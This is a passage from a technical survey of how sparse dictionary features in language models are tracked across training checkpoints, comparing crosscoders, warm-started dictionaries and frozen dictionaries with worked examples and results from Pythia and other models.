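Researchers can avoid matching finished dictionaries by giving each latent the same index at every checkpoint. They can train a crosscoder on all the checkpoints together, start each new dictionary from the previous one's final weights (warm starting), or apply one frozen dictionary throughout. These methods still need a criterion for what makes a feature the same, but they build it into the training procedure. A crosscoder keeps a latent's firing pattern constant, and a frozen dictionary keeps its weights constant. Warm starting keeps neither constant and only makes large weight changes less likely.

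### How a crosscoder shares activations

A crosscoder takes in the activation vectors of several checkpoints at the same token position. If xₛ is the vector at checkpoint s, it computes

h = f(Σₛ Eₛxₛ + b)

x̂ₛ = Dₛh + cₛ

Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix Eₛ, decoder matrix Dₛ and offset cₛ, but all of them share one list of activations h. Latent i therefore has a single activation profile and a separate decoder vector dᵢₛ for each checkpoint. In the standard version, training minimises

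Σₛ ‖xₛ − x̂ₛ‖² + λ Σₛ Σᵢ hᵢ‖dᵢₛ‖

where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty.

Decoder vectors can have any length here. If a feature is missing from a checkpoint, a long decoder vector there adds both error and penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. The lengths therefore indicate when a feature is present. For two checkpoints, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, give the usual measure:

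relative decoder norm = ‖dᵢ₂‖ / (‖dᵢ₁‖ + ‖dᵢ₂‖)

A value near 0 means that the latent belongs mainly to the first checkpoint, and a value near 1 means that it belongs mainly to the second. The measure ignores direction, so a latent whose two decoder vectors have equal length scores 0.5 whether they are perpendicular or point the same way. It also depends on scale, so an unchanged feature would score 0.67 if all activation vectors doubled in length between the checkpoints. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* corrects for this by scaling every checkpoint's activations to the same average length. The paper reports a side effect of this correction in a GPT-2 model, where large position signals early in training took up most of the fixed length and made other features look weak.

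A crosscoder builds in the activation-based criterion. If all activations rotate between checkpoints, the crosscoder's matrices for the later checkpoint can rotate with them without increasing the loss, so a latent's direction can drift. A change in when a feature fires is harder to represent. Suppose a feature is active on 100 mentions of cats at one checkpoint, and on the same mentions plus 100 mentions of dogs at the next, always with strength 1. The two activation profiles have a similarity of 0.71, so matching with a threshold of 0.5 would treat them as one feature. In a crosscoder, a single latent has to average the two patterns, and even the best average fails to reproduce 13% of the squared contribution. Adding a second latent for dogs, with a decoder vector of zero at the first checkpoint, removes this error. The crosscoder then shows one persistent feature and one new feature, although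 a single feature became broader.

The crosscoders in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* relax the shared firing pattern slightly. If zᵢ is the shared value of latent i before the sparsity rule, the latent fires at checkpoint s only if

zᵢ‖dᵢₛ‖ > θᵢ

where θᵢ is a learned threshold. A latent therefore fires on fewer positions at checkpoints where its decoder vector is short. It never fires there on a position where it is silent at a checkpoint with a longer vector. Its firing can become broader or narrower but cannot move to different inputs.

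### Rotation and splitting in Pythia

The study trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, including 20 from before step 10,000. The largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M had 98,304 latents and separate matrices for every checkpoint, for a total of about 4.8 billion weights, roughly 30 times as many as the model itself.

Most latents either were present in the randomly initialised model and later decayed, or began to form around step 1,000. Most of the latter group then persisted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. The decoder vectors of latents that formed during training turned sharply around step 1,000, to directions nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones. They then rotated more slowly, and their final directions were still clearly similar to those just after the turn.

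All the decoder vectors come from a single dictionary training run, so differences between runs cannot explain this movement. The movement is therefore useful evidence alongside the results of Stecher and colleagues. A sharp turn followed by slow rotation would also help explain why they found much more drift from step 1,000 onwards than McCann did from step 3,000.

The size of the early change in direction is less certain. Before step 1,000, these features barely existed and their decoder vectors were short, so their early directions may be mostly noise. The later similarity could be somewhat too high because all checkpoints' decoder matrices started from identical weights.

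A crosscoder also combines the activations of all checkpoints before a latent fires, so a shared activation does not prove that any one checkpoint contains the feature. To test this, the study trained linear probes for each of a crosscoder's 6,144 latents to predict whether the latent would fire from one checkpoint's activations alone. The probe's error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the length of the latent's decoder vector at that checkpoint, so firing tends to be easier to predict at checkpoints where the decoder vector is longer.

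Crosscoders can still split a persistent feature across several latents. In the largest Pythia-160M crosscoder, three latents responded to long passages of repeated text, but each existed only during a different part of training. A search for latents with a decoder cosine above 0.7 to this feature found exactly one at almost every checkpoint after step 2,000. The total number of different latents found this way grew with dictionary size. Tracking latents by index would therefore record several births and deaths for a feature that decoder cosine links into one lineage. The study describes such splits as rare and found them mainly among latents that fire often. It suggests that the firing patterns became more refined during training, a change that an activation shared across checkpoints cannot capture.

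### Effects on the output

A latent can become more or less important to the model even if its firing pattern stays fixed. Bayazit and colleagues measured this for subject–verb agreement in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models of about a billion parameters, using crosscoders with 16,384 latents trained on two or three checkpoints at a time. For each latent, they used gradients to estimate how setting its activation to zero would change the gap between the log-probabilities of the wrong and correct verb forms. They then divided the absolute effect at each checkpoint by the sum of the absolute effects over all checkpoints.

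Four latents from Pythia-1B show how much the shares can vary. The columns give the number of training tokens that the model had seen:

| What the latent responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "man", alone or inside a word | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

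Each latent has the same activation at all three checkpoints, so differences in its effect come from its decoder vectors and from how later layers use them. The latent for "man" almost lost its effect on the task and then regained it. Counting births and deaths by effect would give a different result for this latent than counting them by firing.

Bayazit and colleagues report that this measure finds more meaningful latents for a given task than the relative decoder norm, which compares all latents without reference to any task. However, because the measure uses absolute values, a latent that supports the correct verb at one checkpoint and the wrong verb equally strongly at another would appear equally important at both.

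### A crosscoder compared with separate dictionaries

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) compared a crosscoder with 32 separate dictionaries, one for each checkpoint of Pythia-160M. The data were weights instead of activations, specifically the rows of the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's last activation vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A latent is therefore active for certain vocabulary entries, not at positions in a text.

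| | Separate dictionaries | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 8,192 each | 8,192 |
| Explained variance | 0.73 to 0.82 | 0.78 overall |
| Active latents per row | 925 to 1,150 | 204 |
| Total weights | 403 million | 403 million |

The crosscoder reached a similar fit to the separate dictionaries with about a fifth as many active latents. The comparison is not quite even, because the crosscoder trained for 300 passes over the data and the separate dictionaries for only 100, and He and colleagues did not match their sparsity. It still shows that shared codes need not reduce accuracy much. The activation crosscoders in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* also came close to separate dictionaries in fit and sparsity. However, a similar fit does not show that the shared latents correspond to those that separate dictionaries learn.

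A latent's history can also depend on which checkpoints the crosscoder includes. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of latents were strong early in training and then decayed. When He and colleagues fitted another dictionary to the same model's checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share fell to 0.02%. When they dropped the early checkpoints only after fitting, the share was 25%, so the fall came from fitting the dictionary without those checkpoints, not from the shorter period of observation.

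For activations, *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* found nearly the same overall trends with 16 checkpoints as with 32. The 16 were every second checkpoint across the whole run, so the test did not rule out that leaving out the beginning would change the trends.

### Warm starting and inherited numbers

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced warm starting for this purpose under the name SAE-Track. Each dictionary after the first starts with the trained encoder vectors, decoder vectors and biases of the previous one, then trains on the activations of the next checkpoint. For Pythia-410M, the first dictionary trained on 300 million tokens and most later ones on only 15 million. The series used every saved checkpoint up to step 23,000 and every fifth one after that.

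This is a loose form of the weight-based criterion, since a latent keeps its identity by starting from its old weights. Xu and colleagues justify it with a bound on how far an activation vector can move in one training step:

‖change in x‖ ≤ ηLG

Here η is the learning rate, G is an upper limit on the size of the gradient, and L is an upper limit on how strongly the activations respond to a change in the model's weights. The bound applies to a single step. Most of Pythia's saved checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the bound on movement between them is 1,000 times as large.

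If features move far enough between checkpoints, a latent can keep its index but come to represent a different feature. Suppose two features lie at 0° and 60° in a plane, and latents 1 and 2 point exactly along them. Before the next checkpoint, all activations rotate by 40°, so the features lie at 40° and 100°. The first feature's new direction has a cosine of 0.77 with latent 1 but 0.94 with latent 2, so training may adapt latent 2 to the feature that latent 1 used to represent. The decoder cosine between the old and new versions of latent 2 would then be 0.94, high enough for them to be mistaken for the same feature.

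The same latent index can also come to represent a different feature without any rotation. When a feature disappears, training can reuse its latent to reduce another part of the reconstruction error. *Feature Lottery?* found that a latent can also start responding to new inputs between successive dictionary checkpoints while its decoder vector hardly moves.

Xu and colleagues saw such changes when they read the strongest examples for 256 latents across the series. Some latents responded to the same token throughout. Others switched to a different token or a broader concept, or started with no recognisable pattern and acquired one. One latent first responded to "firm" meaning both "solid" and "company", but by the end its strongest examples were all about companies. Xu and colleagues conclude that strictly tracking the earliest features is not feasible.

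The measurements of direction agree with other evidence that a latent's firing can settle before its direction does. Decoder vectors moved towards their final directions during training and then levelled off, and many kept moving after the latents' meaning appeared stable. However, people judged whether the meaning was stable by reading top examples, which is a looser test than correlating activations. The movement towards the final direction is also partly automatic, because later dictionaries in any chain of small steps are fewer steps from the last one and so tend to resemble it more. The levelling off is better evidence that the directions settled.

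To test whether the order of training caused the results, Xu and colleagues also started from the final dictionary and worked backwards. The overall curves looked the same, so the early dictionaries had not simply used up capacity that later features needed. But the backward series also carries latent numbers over from one dictionary to the next, and similar curves do not show that each number tracked the same feature in both directions. Comparing the forward and backward dictionaries at an early checkpoint would test this. If the numbers are reliable, latent 512, for example, should have nearly the same activation profile in both.

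One measure in the study avoids the numbering problem at early checkpoints. Xu and colleagues took the 25 positions where a latent fired most strongly at the end of training and measured how similar the model's activation vectors at those positions had been earlier, compared with vectors at random positions. The vectors were similar from the start for latents tied to single tokens, but became similar gradually for more abstract concepts. This measure shows when the model began to treat the inputs alike and doesn't depend on what the earlier dictionaries contained.

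### What a frozen dictionary measures

A frozen dictionary uses the same encoder and decoder vectors at every checkpoint, so only the activations of its latents can change. Features are therefore identified by their direction, and if a feature rotates by 60°, its old latent receives only half as much input from it.

The bias can make the activation fall further. Suppose the encoder vector has length one, the bias is −0.8, and the feature occurs on three tokens with strengths 1, 2 and 3. Before the turn, the latent's activations are 0.2, 1.2 and 2.2, averaging 1.2. After a turn of 60°, the inputs are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the activations are 0, 0.2 and 0.7, averaging 0.3. The latent has lost three quarters of its average activation and no longer fires on one of the tokens, although the model still represents the feature as strongly as before.

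When the encoder is frozen, a feature that keeps its direction but halves in strength can give the same activations as one that keeps its strength but turns. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two changes in a study of how networks lose old skills when they learn new ones. It describes a later layer as reading a feature through the dot product r · φ, where r is a readout vector and φ is the feature's vector. If r stays the same, as a frozen encoder vector does, either turning or shrinking φ can weaken the signal. Retraining r recovers the signal if the feature has only turned and does not overlap more with others.

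*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* trained its dictionary on activations pooled from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and the checkpoints of its reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so the dictionary covers more of the training run than one trained on the base model alone would. The study then froze the dictionary and compared each latent's average activation at the start and end of reinforcement learning. Only about ten latents changed substantially. The largest change was 0.060 at layer 27, compared with 0.013 at layer 6. The latents that strengthened mostly responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical markup and breaks between steps, while those that weakened included latents for the objects and units in the problems.

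Pooling improves the fit at later checkpoints but does not distinguish a feature that changed direction from one that weakened. A feature whose direction changed enough could still appear as two latents, one suppressed and one amplified.

The study also added the decoder vectors of the amplified latents to the base model's activations. This raised the share of answers that were correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. Random directions had no comparable effect. This is good evidence that the amplified directions influence the output, but it does not show whether the suppressed features weakened or moved.

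### When adapting the dictionary helps

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* compares frozen and adapted dictionaries on models trained repeatedly on their own output. It first works out the cost of an outdated dictionary for a simple linear case, in which the dictionary projects activations onto a subspace. The extra error is

staleness penalty = tr[(Pₛ − P₀)Σₛ]

where P₀ is the projection learned at the start, Pₛ is the best projection for generation s, Σₛ is the covariance matrix of the activations at that generation, and tr adds up the diagonal entries.

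Suppose activations in a plane have a variance of 4 along one direction and 1 along the perpendicular direction. The best one-direction dictionary uses the first. Turning that dictionary direction by θ increases the unexplained variance by (4 − 1) sin²θ, which is 2.25 at 60°, out of a total variance of 5. If the two variances are equal, the increase is zero at every angle. A frozen dictionary can therefore still fit well while features turn within the space it already covers.

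The experiments compared Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with control models that had the same amount of further training on real text. Adapting the original dictionary to each generation removed most of the gap in reconstruction between the two groups. In Pythia, however, it did not fully restore the organisation of the latents. Probes limited to the one, two or five most informative latents still did worse than in the control models, but probes that used all the latents did about as well, so the information was still present but spread over more latents. In Gemma, adaptation largely restored the performance of probes limited to a few latents.

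In the linear case, the way latents divide up information can change without affecting reconstruction. Suppose one of two latents carries a property completely. Rotating both latents by 45° within their plane leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but each latent then carries only half of the property's variance. A sparse dictionary has less freedom to mix latents in this way, since the rotated version needs two active latents where one was enough. The study did not train new dictionaries from scratch, so it does not show whether the Pythia model itself came to spread out the information or whether the adapted dictionary stayed too close to its old solution.

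### Checking the methods with both criteria

If a method guarantees that a feature will score as similar across checkpoints on some measure, that measure cannot be used to test the method. For example, a crosscoder latent's activations correlate perfectly across checkpoints (apart from the effects of a separate threshold rule), and the decoder cosine between checkpoints is always 1 for a latent in a frozen dictionary.

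To check a latent shared across checkpoints in a crosscoder, a researcher can train separate dictionaries at two of the checkpoints and look in each for a latent with the same activation profile. If the correlation is 0.9 at the first checkpoint but 0.5 at the second, and seed pairs at both checkpoints usually give 0.9, the shared latent has probably averaged two firing patterns. Decoder cosines help detect the opposite error, where the crosscoder splits a single feature over time. This may have happened if one latent fades just as another with a similar decoder direction appears.

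In a warm-started series, correlating each latent's activations with those of its successor shows whether the inherited index still refers to the same function. Matching the activation profiles with the Hungarian algorithm then shows whether a latent with a different index would be a better successor. A simple control is to continue training the old dictionary on the old checkpoint for another 15 million tokens. If 3% of latents match better to a different index in the control, and 10% do between checkpoints, dictionary training alone could account for about a third of the changes.

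When a latent in a frozen dictionary fires more weakly on a later checkpoint, the model may still represent the same feature along a different direction. A linear probe can test for this with less compute than training a second dictionary on the later checkpoint. The probe is trained to predict, from the later checkpoint's activations, where the latent fired on the earlier one. If it succeeds on new text, the information is still present, and the weaker activation does not mean that the feature has vanished. This does not show that the model still represents the property as a single feature, because the probe can also combine several features that together predict the old firing pattern.
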